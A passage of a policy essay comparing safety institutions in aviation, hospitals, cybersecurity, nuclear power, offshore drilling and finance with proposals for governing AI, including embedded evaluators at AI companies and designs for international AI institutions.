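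Macrae argues for his explanation but doesn't test it by comparing hospitals that investigate their reports with hospitals that don't. He had also advised the parliamentary committee that recommended an independent investigator for England's health service. Continuing harm in hospitals doesn't settle whether he is right either. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, which tests a way of adding action and feedback to hospital reporting, cites a study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals in which preventable harm occurred in 7 per cent of admissions, but nobody knows what the figure would have been without reporting. Still, Macrae's explanation fits the aviation record closely. Hospitals kept the duty to report but lost two support factors, a neutral recipient and people with the time and skill to investigate.

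*The impact of "To Err Is Human" on patient safety in anesthesiology* similarly criticizes the whole movement for focusing more on the large-scale transfer of successful interventions from other fields, such as checklists from aviation, than on understanding how they worked.

### An accident board for cyberattacks

In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board to study major cyberattacks, somewhat as the NTSB studies air crashes. Its part-time members were government officials and experts from private companies. It published three reports, on a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, on a group of young hackers called Lapsus$, and on the theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft's servers by hackers based in China.

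The Cyber Safety Review Board lacked the NTSB's independence and powers. It was an advisory committee inside the Department of Homeland Security, and it couldn't force a company to answer questions. Some of its members came from security companies, according to Dark Reading, so it could end up reviewing a member's rival or customer.

Even so, its report on Microsoft was severe. According to The Hacker News' *DHS Advisory Committee Memberships* (2025), the report blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company. The board also got Microsoft to correct its published explanation of how the hackers probably obtained a crucial digital key. Microsoft had told the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but changed it only months later, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

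An investigator without legal powers can therefore sometimes find out a lot. But Microsoft had strong reasons to cooperate, because it sells a great deal of software to the US government, whose emails the hackers had stolen. A company with weaker reasons might have told the investigators nothing.

The board's lack of independence did more damage. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the department's acting secretary dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that the board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers linked to China had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. The dismissals removed everyone conducting the inquiry, though the members could reapply for their posts.

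The official reason was to stop the "misuse of resources". In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former adviser to the department called the decision dangerous and purely political. A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers, but objected that nobody had replacements ready. The order covered every advisory committee in the department, so it isn't evidence that anyone wanted to stop this particular inquiry. The board was vulnerable because Biden had placed it within the department.

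A law would have protected the cyber board better, though not completely. The president may legally remove a member of the NTSB only for reasons such as neglect of duty, yet Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in 2025. The NTSB still had its other members and its staff, and it completed its investigation of that year's collision over the Potomac. The cyber board's designers copied the NTSB's expert panel and public report, but not the legal protection that lets an investigation outlast a change of government.

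### Nuclear peer review and offshore drilling

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the electricity companies that owned America's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experts from other companies' plants. It doesn't publish the ratings it gives plants, but the industry's chief executives learn each other's results at their annual meeting.

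INPO's member companies have incentives beyond embarrassment in front of their peers. They insure their plants through a jointly owned insurer that takes INPO's ratings into account, so a poor rating can cost them money. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than a plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. Another meltdown anywhere could also turn the public against every plant.

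INPO also has a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner made major changes only after the Commission shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

INPO's effect on nuclear safety is difficult to determine. David Victor, a professor of public policy, wrote in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that INPO has improved both safety and economic performance, and has provided the model for a global body that helps review nearly every reactor. He sits on INPO's advisory board, so he knows it well but isn't neutral. Unplanned shutdowns of American reactors became much rarer after 1979, but government rules and operator training were changing at the same time. INPO's reviews have also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten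 almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In January 2011, the national commission on the disaster recommended that the oil industry supplement government regulation with a safety institute modelled on INPO, which the nuclear industry had created after the Three Mile Island accident. The commission warned against housing the new institute in the American Petroleum Institute, because that organisation lobbies for oil companies and had often opposed stricter safety rules.

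The industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety later in 2011, as part of the American Petroleum Institute. The centre shares lessons between companies and accredits the outside auditors who check their safety management. Both functions are useful, and federal rules require such audits. But the centre doesn't rate companies in front of their rivals, as INPO does, and no shared insurer charges them more for a bad result. BP, which had leased the Deepwater Horizon, largely insured itself.

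Some of the differences were outside the industry's control. In 1979 most electricity companies had a local monopoly, so their engineers could show visitors from other companies everything without helping a competitor. Oil companies compete for the same fields and guard their methods. They do share some of the consequences of a disaster. In 2010 the government halted all companies' deepwater drilling for several months. That gave them a common interest in safety, but a temporary halt is a weaker threat than permanently losing public consent.

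The United States has had no comparable offshore blowout since 2010, but this is very weak evidence that the centre works. Suppose that such a disaster happens on average once in 40 years. The chance of 16 years without one is

(1 − 1/40)<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.67

even if nothing has improved. The same caution applies to the absence of another American meltdown since INPO began. For offshore drilling, we know which support factors the industry left out, chiefly independence from its lobbyists and a financial penalty for poor ratings, but not how many accidents this has caused or failed to prevent.

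### An INPO for AI, and evaluators inside the companies

Victor wants AI companies to build their own version of INPO. He says regulation has two jobs, learning about new risks and punishing companies that break rules, and he thinks INPO succeeded by doing only the first. In his view, outsiders who don't know what to look for can do more harm than good, so the industry has to supply the experts. A handful of American companies could start the scheme because they control most of the frontier market.

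Victor's use of nuclear history is better than a general comparison of AI with nuclear power because he names conditions that made INPO work and checks whether some of them hold for AI. He admits that AI companies won't want to lend one another their best engineers or let their secrets leak, and suggests hiring engineers who care about safety to staff the reviews full-time. He also writes that industries regulate themselves partly because they fear harsher regulation by the government, and that the US government seems to have lost the ability to make this threat. If he is right, AI lacks the threat of government regulation, the support factor that mattered at Peach Bottom.

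AI companies also don't share liability. OpenAI, for example, doesn't have to pay if an Anthropic model causes a disaster. A legislature could change this with a law like the one that makes reactor owners share liability. Without such a law, the companies have a common interest only to the extent that the public blames all of them for what one has done.

Anthropic and OpenAI have instead promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the pledge on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI soon matched it. In the White House accord later that month, six companies made a voluntary promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, talk to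 staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

Such access would be a big improvement on testing a finished model from outside, because an evaluator who can watch the training and read internal records doesn't have to rely on test results alone. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research stresses the limits of test results in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The plan resembles INPO in this respect, since INPO's teams look at how people run a plant as well as at the state of its equipment.

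Victor's objection is that embedded evaluators lack independence. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety | Embedded evaluators, as of early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the company | INPO staff and experts from other plants | Accredited outside auditors | An outside firm or non-profit organisation |
| Who chooses them | INPO | The company | The company |
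| Who pays | All the plant owners together | The company | The company, or in some pilots the evaluator |
| What a bad result can cost | Higher insurance costs and standing among other chief executives | Trouble with the federal regulator | Bad publicity, if the evaluator can publish |

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The principle is sound, because an evaluator that hopes to win other contracts from a company has a reason to go easy on it. But the group also has an interest in the rule, which would exclude a large competitor.

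The right to publish matters more for AI evaluators than for INPO, which can keep its ratings private because insurers and other chief executives act on them. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic's position seemed to have softened three days later, when it told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes only confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts.

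The companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who moves from one to another could carry secrets. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but remove much of what makes peer review useful. INPO's reviewers can recognise a bad habit because they have seen how other plants do the same job.

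Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees around the start of October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two also said that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. California protects employees who report serious risks to the authorities, but that protection probably doesn't cover what they tell a private evaluator.

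The companies could fix several of these problems without new laws. They could pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluators, promise in writing not to punish staff for talking to them, and give up the right to approve reports. It would be harder to penalize companies for ignoring the findings. An AI company that dislikes its evaluator's conclusions can currently hire a different one, while an electricity company that left INPO would have trouble insuring its reactors.

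## Which findings transferred and which did not

When one industry has copied another's safety institution, we can sometimes see how the copy worked out. AI has almost no such record, so for most cases we can only check whether the conditions behind a finding also exist in AI. The table compares the cases. "Evidence at home" means evidence from the field where the finding originated.

| Case | Finding | How specific | Evidence at home | Support factors for AI | Use in AI policy |
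|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology as a whole | States can limit the spread of a dangerous technology | Whole technology | Weak, since alliances, cost and luck also mattered | Has rivalry between powers; lacks a line between civilian and military use | Calls for a "Manhattan Project" or an "IAEA for AI" |
| Nuclear diplomacy and secrecy in the 1940s | Secrets leak, and a rival that expects to catch up refuses to stop | Single episodes | Good on what happened, weak on why | Has determined rivals; lacks a shock like Hiroshima | Arguments only |
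| Internet, encryption and genetic engineering | Controls last while people agree with them | Whole technologies | Weak, since commercial demand changed too | Lacks agreement on the risks | Arguments about open models |
| Electricity | Large economic effects wait for firms to reorganise | Whole technology | Fair, for factories | Has slow adoption by firms; misuse needn't wait for it | Arguments against licensing |
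| Nuclear material accountancy | Inspectors can turn a suspicion into a credible finding | Mechanism | Good for this claim, weak for preventing weapons | Has countable chips; lacks a way to see what they compute | Proposals |
| Drug approval | The power to refuse makes companies produce evidence | Mechanism | Good | Has few developers; lacks a single intended use and tests that models can't recognise | Voluntary testing before release |
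| Aviation incident reporting | People report mistakes to a neutral body that protects them | Mechanism | Good for reporting, unknown for accidents | Has detailed logs; lacks shared terms and a neutral recipient | Laws in California, New York and the EU |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Rivals can agree on conduct without limiting their forces | Mechanism | Thin | Lacks quick attribution and agreed rules | A US–China channel with a similar aim |
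| Surgical checklist | Large gains with strong support, little change under a mandate | Copied mechanism | Good | Depends on training and leadership inside companies | Mainly a warning about mandates |
| Hospital incident reporting | Reports teach little without investigators | Copied mechanism | Plausible but untested | Lacks investigators with legal powers | The AI Incident Database has the same gap |
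| Cyber Safety Review Board | An inquiry needs legal protection from the government | Copied mechanism | One clear case | Lacks a protected investigator | Private reviews of the Hugging Face breach |
| Nuclear peer review, copied offshore | Peer review needs penalties behind it | Copied mechanism | Uncertain, since disasters are rare | Has few companies; lacks shared liability | Embedded evaluators |

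The narrower findings tend to have better evidence. The FAA and NASA ran similar reporting programmes a year apart, and regulators in America and Europe handled thalidomide differently, so researchers can see roughly what difference the procedures made. But these findings also establish less. For example, we can't infer how many crashes pilots' reports prevent from the fact that pilots will report to NASA.

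Policymakers haven't always followed the evidence. Calls for an AI Manhattan Project rely on one of the weakest comparisons in the table, and three jurisdictions have passed AI incident-reporting laws that lack several of the conditions that helped such reporting in aviation.

The closest thing to a finding that has already transferred to AI comes from medicine. Rost reports that by early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, 76 per cent of them in radiology and none based on generative AI. Most do a narrow task with a fixed algorithm, so reviewers can judge how well they perform. For devices that will change after approval, the FDA has a procedure in which the company plans the changes in advance. These devices therefore meet two conditions that frontier models don't: they have a stated use and they stay within known limits.

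Rost rates accountability under this system as strong because the FDA can demand evidence and withdraw a product. This is one analyst's judgement of the procedure, and it doesn't show how much patients benefit. It still suggests that approval regulation can work for AI products that resemble other medical products, and that the difficulty is with general-purpose models rather than with software in general.

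### The argument for studying mechanisms

A researcher who studies a specific mechanism can list the conditions it depends on and check each one. With material accountancy, for example, inspectors could count chips but have no proven way to tell what the chips have computed. A government that wants an inspectorate therefore knows which research to fund. It would learn much less from a general comparison between AI and nuclear technology.

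Different fields have tried the same mechanism, such as incident reporting, so researchers can compare the results. Hospitals learned less from incident reports than aviation did, plausibly because hospitals had no neutral body to receive them. The comparison doesn't prove this, because hospitals differ from airlines in many other ways, but a hospital could test the idea by sending its reports to a neutral body.

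A list of conditions also shows how demanding a proposal is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a mechanism has five independent conditions and that each is 80 per cent likely to hold for AI. The chance that all of them hold is

0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33

With only two conditions, the chance is 0.8<sup>2</sup> = 0.64. With five, someone could be fairly confident of each one and still have to expect the mechanism to fail. For an 80 per cent chance of success, each of the five would have to be about 96 per cent likely.

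A law that guaranteed two of the five conditions, perhaps by protecting people who report and giving inspectors a right of entry, would raise the chance that all five hold to 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51 per cent. Real conditions are also seldom independent. A government that cares enough to grant a right of entry will probably also pay for inspectors, so the chance that all five hold could be well above 33 per cent, though never above 80.

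This arithmetic can make a mechanism look worse than a broad analogy, but only because nobody has listed the analogy's conditions. A government that copied the whole nuclear regime would have to meet every condition for accountancy and many others.

### Regimes, survivors and diagnoses

A mechanism may work only because of the institutions around it. INPO, for instance, needed the federal regulator behind it at Peach Bottom.

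Anti-money-laundering rules are another example. Banks have to check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, but criminals can evade these rules by using foreign banks, informal transfers or cryptocurrency. Ansari argues that the rules survive such evasion only because governments have built international bodies to coordinate them. The main one, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), sets standards. Countries undergo mutual evaluations, and their financial intelligence units work together in the Egmont Group. Without similar coordination, if one country made its cloud providers check their AI customers, the customers it most wanted to catch could switch to foreign providers.

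Defenders of mechanisms can correctly reply that the surrounding regime is just a longer list of support factors, which a government can use to see what else it has to build. But each added condition makes it less likely that all of them hold, and people may not think to mention a condition they have always had. The nutrition programme in Bangladesh failed because its designers overlooked who controlled a family's food. If the list grows to include a regulator, a treaty, an insurer and public fear of a meltdown, the researcher is again studying most of nuclear power, though with a better idea of which parts matter.

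Another objection is that researchers mostly study institutions that survived, which can mislead them. In an invented example, 20 industries set up incident-reporting systems, 16 with a neutral recipient and 4 without. Four of the 16 last, and so does one of the 4, so the survival rate is 25 per cent either way. A researcher who studied only the five survivors would find that four had a neutral recipient, and could wrongly conclude that neutrality helped them last.

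The remedy is to study failures as well, such as the FAA's own reporting programme and the Cyber Safety Review Board. Researchers can also set their selection rules in advance, as Rost did before rating six ways of governing AI. Rost included voluntary commitments by AI companies despite their weak design, because they are what governs the most capable models in practice, and examined the overall pattern with and without them. These methods still miss failures that nobody wrote down. The problem is worse for whole technologies, because there has been only one atomic age, and if it had ended in a large nuclear war, there might be few historians left to draw lessons from it.

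Choosing a mechanism also means deciding what the problem is. *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) is a book about why governments in poor countries struggle to carry out their policies. It criticises defining a problem as the lack of a particular solution, because adopting that solution then counts as success whether or not it solves anything. People can easily make this mistake by treating the lack of an IAEA for AI as the problem.

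The wrong diagnosis could also lead to the wrong law. After the Australian incident of 2026, for example, a legislator might want a shorter reporting deadline, but that wouldn't have helped OpenAI notice the problem sooner.

Asking people what effect they claim for a mechanism makes them state the problem it is meant to solve, but they may still have chosen the wrong problem. Reading more widely can help, because the history of a technology includes problems nobody expected at the time. However, comparisons with whole technologies also assume a view of what the problem is. Someone who fears losing a race is more likely to think of the Manhattan Project, while someone who fears a catastrophe is more likely to think of the IAEA.

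### Copies that keep the form and lose the function

The most serious objection to copying mechanisms comes from research on foreign aid. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" for when organisations adopt the outward form of successful ones elsewhere to hide that they don't do the same job. *Building State Capability* compares such organisations to the scarlet kingsnake, which has the coloured bands of the deadly coral snake but no venom.

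One example is rural schooling in India. In 1996 a survey in selected states found 48 per cent of teachers absent. From 2001 the national government paid for more teachers, training and better buildings, and enrolment rose. Surveyors returned in 2008 and again found 48 per cent absent. The second figure was preliminary, and absence might have risen without the reforms, but they had not solved the problem.

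In the Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission provided a modern, multimillion-dollar jail and courthouse. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while 800 cases waited. Uganda's anti-corruption laws scored 99 out of 100, according to *Building State Capability*, but the country had the largest rated gap between law and practice.

The book's explanation is that organisations need legitimacy to attract money and staff, and they can earn it by producing results or by looking like organisations that do. The appearance of results is enough if outsiders judge them by their budgets, training sessions and compliance with procedure, and no competitor can replace them. Private companies do this too, for instance when a start-up imitates Apple to impress investors.

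Ontario's hospitals reported using the surgical checklist in almost every operation, which may be an example from a rich country of reporting a safety practice without showing that it worked. AI companies could do the same. Outsiders can easily count the tests a company has run or read the name of its auditor, but they can seldom tell whether the tests made a model safer. It would be more useful to know how often an evaluator's findings delayed a release or changed a model.

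An order from the top may not be enough to prevent mimicry. In Rajasthan, researchers worked with the senior officer in charge of the police to test several reforms, including changes to officers' schedules. They assigned some police to adopt the reforms and others to carry on as before. For several of the reforms, the two groups behaved identically because those assigned to the reforms hadn't made the changes.

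New organisations can also fail when they have to carry out tasks beyond their ability before they have had time to learn, which Pritchett and colleagues call "premature load bearing". An AI agency that had to count chips, license models and investigate accidents from its first day would run this risk. Nuclear safeguards, by contrast, began with research and experimental reactors.

A government that founds an "IAEA for AI" because AI reminds it of nuclear weapons is at least as likely to copy only the agency's form as one that studies the agency itself. The risk of mimicry is therefore not a reason to prefer whole-technology analogies. Officials can check for mimicry by writing down the steps by which the institution is supposed to produce its results and asking whether each one is happening.

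Pritchett and colleagues also accept that copying makes sense when a problem has a universal technical solution, such as an effective vaccine. They expect it to fail when success depends on a great many discretionary decisions, as in teaching and health care. If so, random checks of chip identifiers should be fairly easy to copy, since the inspector follows a rule and either finds the chip or doesn't. Investigating an incident or judging a company's safety case takes much more discretion, so a government would probably have to develop that skill itself. Evidence from surgical checklists somewhat supports this distinction, since better-timed antibiotics have a clearer benefit than better conversation.

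### What only the wider comparison supplies

To explain why a state would let inspectors in, researchers have to study the rivalry around the technology and the bargains governments made, because they can't learn this from inspection methods. This is the best reason to keep the wider comparison.

Hatz describes a study by Barnhart (2022) of the US-Soviet space race, which found that prestige helped drive the competition and suggested the same might be true of AI. If so, a government might keep racing after its military and economic reasons had weakened, and better verification wouldn't remove its motive. A single race can't show how strong this motive will be between the United States and China, but someone who studied only inspection methods might never have considered prestige.

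Other lessons are about politics. O'Keefe (2024), whom Hatz also reviews, proposes a "Chips for Peace" agreement modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and restrict essential inputs to countries that stay out. Counting chips could help enforce this bargain, but the bargain gives other countries their reason to accept the count. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that such clubs can deepen the divide between advanced countries and everyone else, a complaint people also make about the nuclear regime.

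Timing is harder to study through a single procedure, because the procedure may look the same before and after it becomes politically possible. States accepted much wider nuclear inspections only after Iraq's secret programme came to light. Bommasani and colleagues use the histories of the internet, consumer products and energy to argue that early policy windows matter, and that governments should secure transparency while they can. A legislature can't predict from three histories how long its own window will stay open, but it has reason not to assume that it can always act later.

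The same researchers also draw a warning from the oil and tobacco industries, where companies misrepresented critical data at important moments for policy. They explicitly deny that AI companies must have the same motives or that AI will develop in the same way. As Hatz argues, a warning doesn't need a close resemblance between the two cases. But even a warning from a whole industry is more useful when somebody identifies the conditions it depends on. This one applies if companies know more about the risks than the government does and could lose money by disclosing them, and both conditions are plausible for AI.

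### Combining precedents by function

Many researchers conclude that no existing institution would suit AI if copied whole, and Hatz finds several proposals that take different functions from different bodies. Belfield's proposal, for example, combines national regulation, counterparts to the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts by identifying eight functions that an international system might have to perform. Four concern the technology itself: safety research, expert consensus, developing frontier AI and giving people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries adopt them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper then groups the functions into four possible institutions.

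- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence about opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents include the FATF, the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring AI to people whom the market serves badly. One precedent is Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries.
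- An AI Safety Project would bring together researchers, computing power and models, much as CERN brings physicists together.

The best parts of the paper identify conditions that AI lacks. The IPCC assessment it cites had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, whereas a commission on advanced AI would have had relatively little research on its risks to assess. A safety project would depend on companies for access to their models, and it might draw safety researchers away from those companies.

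Ho and colleagues also show that monitoring doesn't require a body like the IAEA. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A more intrusive body could check whether each country had adopted and enforced good rules, as the FATF and ICAO do. Inspections of data centres would be more intrusive still. Governments could start with a form of monitoring they might accept, though the lighter forms would catch less cheating.

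The proposal to adapt aviation's incentives to AI needs more work. States refuse entry to flights from places without ICAO certification, and the proposal suggests that they could similarly restrict AI imports from uncertified countries. This incentive depends on control of entry, which states have only partly for AI. An aircraft has to land somewhere, so a government can turn it away. A government could block a foreign company's online service with some effort, but it would struggle to keep out a model that people can download.

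The paper matches institutions to tasks, but it also says little about whether those institutions performed the tasks well or achieved their aims. Ho and colleagues don't claim to have found the most promising grouping, and they leave open whether new or existing bodies should do the work.

Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, addresses a different problem, which is that people can make a finished model more capable through the way they use it. Ansari therefore looks for ways to govern a model's use as well as its training. Millions of small uses don't much resemble a few nuclear plants, so Ansari turns to three other monitoring systems.

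Finance shows that banks can check customers and report suspicious transactions on a very large scale, under rules that have spread to more than 200 jurisdictions over thirty years. It also shows that regulators need to keep updating reporting thresholds. Monitoring medicines after approval shows how a regulator can watch a product as people use it and pick out a few severe harms from many minor ones. Ansari takes from aviation the separation of reporting from liability, and of investigators from both regulators and airlines.

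Ansari concludes that none of the three models fits AI exactly, and keeps arms control as a further model for agreements between governments. That is sensible, but the lessons are unevenly supported. The spread of financial rules shows that banks can carry out the checks, but Ansari gives no figure for how much money laundering the checks prevent. The aviation lesson has better support, from the contrast between the FAA's programme and NASA's. Having a regulator collect the reports could help when a company would rather hide a problem.

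Ansari's most useful contribution is to ask who would operate each mechanism. The paper rates 20 of them, including customer checks, output filters and cryptographic proof of which model is running, in four settings. Seven would be central tools for a national government, five for an international agreement, ten for cloud platforms and only one for an industry that regulates itself. No mechanism is central in all four. Three kinds of verification can't work under self-regulation as Ansari defines it, because they need an independent certifier. Researchers can use these ratings to check the worry about surrounding regimes case by case.

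They are still one author's judgements. A second person rated how ready 7 of the 20 mechanisms were for use and gave the same rating for 5. Ansari also finds that none of the 20 would adequately constrain a powerful state running AI on its own hardware, which leaves that problem to controls on chips and agreements between governments.

Ansari notes that none of the four institutions in Ho and colleagues' paper corresponds cleanly to finance, medicine or aviation, and takes this as evidence that the design of institutions for governing AI use is still an open problem. But the two papers overlap more than this suggests, because both draw on the FATF. Ho and colleagues focus on how it gets governments to adopt its standards, and Ansari mainly on the checks that those standards require of banks. Pressure on governments works if they care about their standing or their access to markets. For the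 checks to work, transactions have to pass through a bank. The nearest equivalent for AI is a cloud platform, but a model running on someone's own computer doesn't use one.

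## Why researchers disagree about the two approaches

Researchers can study the same precedent for different purposes, as Ho and colleagues and Ansari do with the Financial Action Task Force. Much of the disagreement about precedents comes from such differences and disappears once researchers say what they are trying to find out. The remaining disagreements are about facts or about what AI will turn out to be.

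### Two questions about one agreement

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, separates research that clarifies the problems from research that identifies options for dealing with them, and puts guidance from history in the first group. In this scheme, researchers study history to learn what kind of problem AI poses and use other sources to draft laws. Horowitz and Kahn, however, want "practical, sector-specific governance", so they judge the nuclear comparison by whether it offers usable options.

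People who agree that the nuclear case is worth studying can still want to learn different things from it. Suppose the United States and China were considering a limit on training runs. One question is whether they would accept it, which depends on their rivalry and on what each would get in return. Another is whether either could catch the other cheating, which depends on chips, logs and access. Among the works that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues use nuclear history to address the first question, and Baker uses it to address the second.

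Scharre and Lamberth (2022), whom Hatz also reviews, combine the two questions in a test for arms control of military AI. They would limit only specific, well-defined capabilities, and only where a limit is mutually desirable and technically feasible, which includes being verifiable. Because a proposal must meet both conditions, neither kind of research can replace the other.

The answers also affect each other, because a government is more likely to accept a limit if it can tell whether its rival is complying. Hickey (2024), in Hatz's summary, draws on the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and argues that AI verification will require better technical ways to distinguish permitted systems from restricted ones. If engineers found them, governments might accept an agreement that looks politically naive today.

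### What people expect AI to become

Researchers often justify the nuclear comparison by the amount of harm AI could do. Hatz finds that they see nuclear weapons as the most relevant precedent for global risks, and there are few others. Elon Musk has called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Someone who believes this is unlikely to think that the regulation of bank loans offers many lessons for governing AI.

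People who expect AI to spread gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, tend to look to ordinary regulators. Horowitz and Kahn complain that the nuclear analogy emphasises weapons too much and prosperity too little. The Internet Governance Project's *A review of the draft report of the California working group* (2025) takes a similar view in criticising a draft of the report by Bommasani and colleagues. It dismisses the fear of a sudden leap in AI's abilities and finds the listed risks familiar, since malware, bias and malfunctions all existed before frontier models. It therefore recommends rules for particular applications, such as flight control, and opposes general rules for models.

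Expectations can also affect which histories people consult. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in June 2024. The organisers set aside doomsday scenarios and asked how AI could lead to a broadly desirable future. They then presented three histories chosen for their possible relevance to AI: machines that displaced workers, the economic effects of technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. A workshop about catastrophe would probably have included the atomic bomb, though this is only an inference.

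Researchers' expectations about AI seem to influence which field they study more than whether they study a whole technology or a single procedure. Ortega worries about thousands of deaths and borrows one procedure, incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change and compare AI with electricity as a whole. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* describes AI risk as growing far faster than efforts to respond, but still rejects the comparison with disease. Its objection is about institutions, because countries have mandatory standards for reporting disease and everyone knows which bodies receive the reports. That is a good reason not to assume that AI has the same protection, though some governments have since passed reporting laws for AI.

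Evidence can settle part of this disagreement. The Internet Governance Project's reviewer wrote in March 2025 that there was no evidence that frontier models had been a "game-changer" for problems such as malware. That claim is much harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. The breach was nowhere near a catastrophe, so it doesn't show that people who expect one are right.

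Evidence can't settle how much attention an unlikely disaster deserves. Two researchers could both put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and still disagree about whether to design institutions around it. Vermeer avoids choosing by making his advice conditional on how risky, costly and controllable AI proves to be. This is reasonable for a researcher, but a legislature has to decide before it knows these things.

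### Historians and the people who compare procedures

Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna who has written a history of the IAEA, objects to taking institutions out of their historical context. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, an essay on the website of a research centre in Aachen, she argues that nuclear history offers lessons but no "blueprints", and that anyone comparing nuclear technology with AI should avoid "ahistorical juxtapositions".

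Her main reason is that states designed the nuclear regime to serve other aims besides managing risk. When Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, he wanted to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons. He also wanted to make nuclear development look legitimate despite its dangers, draw public attention away from military uses of nuclear technology, and shape the new world order. States adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

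Politics may be one reason early nuclear safeguards agreements gave inspectors so little power to look for undeclared facilities. Someone who copies the procedures in those agreements could therefore copy a political concession, mistaking it for something that made the agreements work.

Röhrlich also questions claims about nuclear technology as a whole. Klyman and Piliero, for example, argue that peaceful and military uses can be separated for nuclear technology but not for AI. Röhrlich replies that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between the two lay, and that governments and experts had to negotiate it. But inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and nobody has a comparable measurement for AI software.

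The other claim is that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. She calls this too simple. The IAEA was founded in 1957, more than a decade after the war ended, and several people involved in early nuclear policy thought they couldn't prevent the spread.

Other historians want people to know where AI itself came from. The American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a handout for congressional staff, traces it to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College and to scientists with military connections who marketed it to the government. The association tries to avoid policy prescriptions in these briefings, so a staff member might leave with better questions about AI but without proposed wording for a bill.

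People who study regulation more often compare procedures directly. Hatz describes a group of works that draw on nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. One of them, by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), borrows the nuclear safety principle that developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Others propose that private auditors check a company's management and security under public supervision, while a public body tests the models for the most serious dangers. Neither idea depends on how the Cold War began. None of these researchers says that academic training explains why they differ from Röhrlich. That explanation is an inference, and the difference could equally come from the questions they ask.

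Some historians also generalise. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, considers nuclear secrecy alongside genetic engineering and the lie detector. It says no case is "a perfect analogy" but still draws general principles, the first of which is that experts can't be left to police themselves.

Its account of genetic engineering shows how context can reveal a procedure that a shorter one would miss. Officials and residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, also helped govern this research, though people usually credit the scientists at Asilomar. The mayor held a hearing on the experiments at Harvard and MIT on the evening in June 1976 when federal guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations came out. A local review board then met in public twice a week throughout the autumn, and the city threatened to ban the research if the board couldn't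 agree on acceptable rules. Residents asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. The city council passed an ordinance in February 1977.

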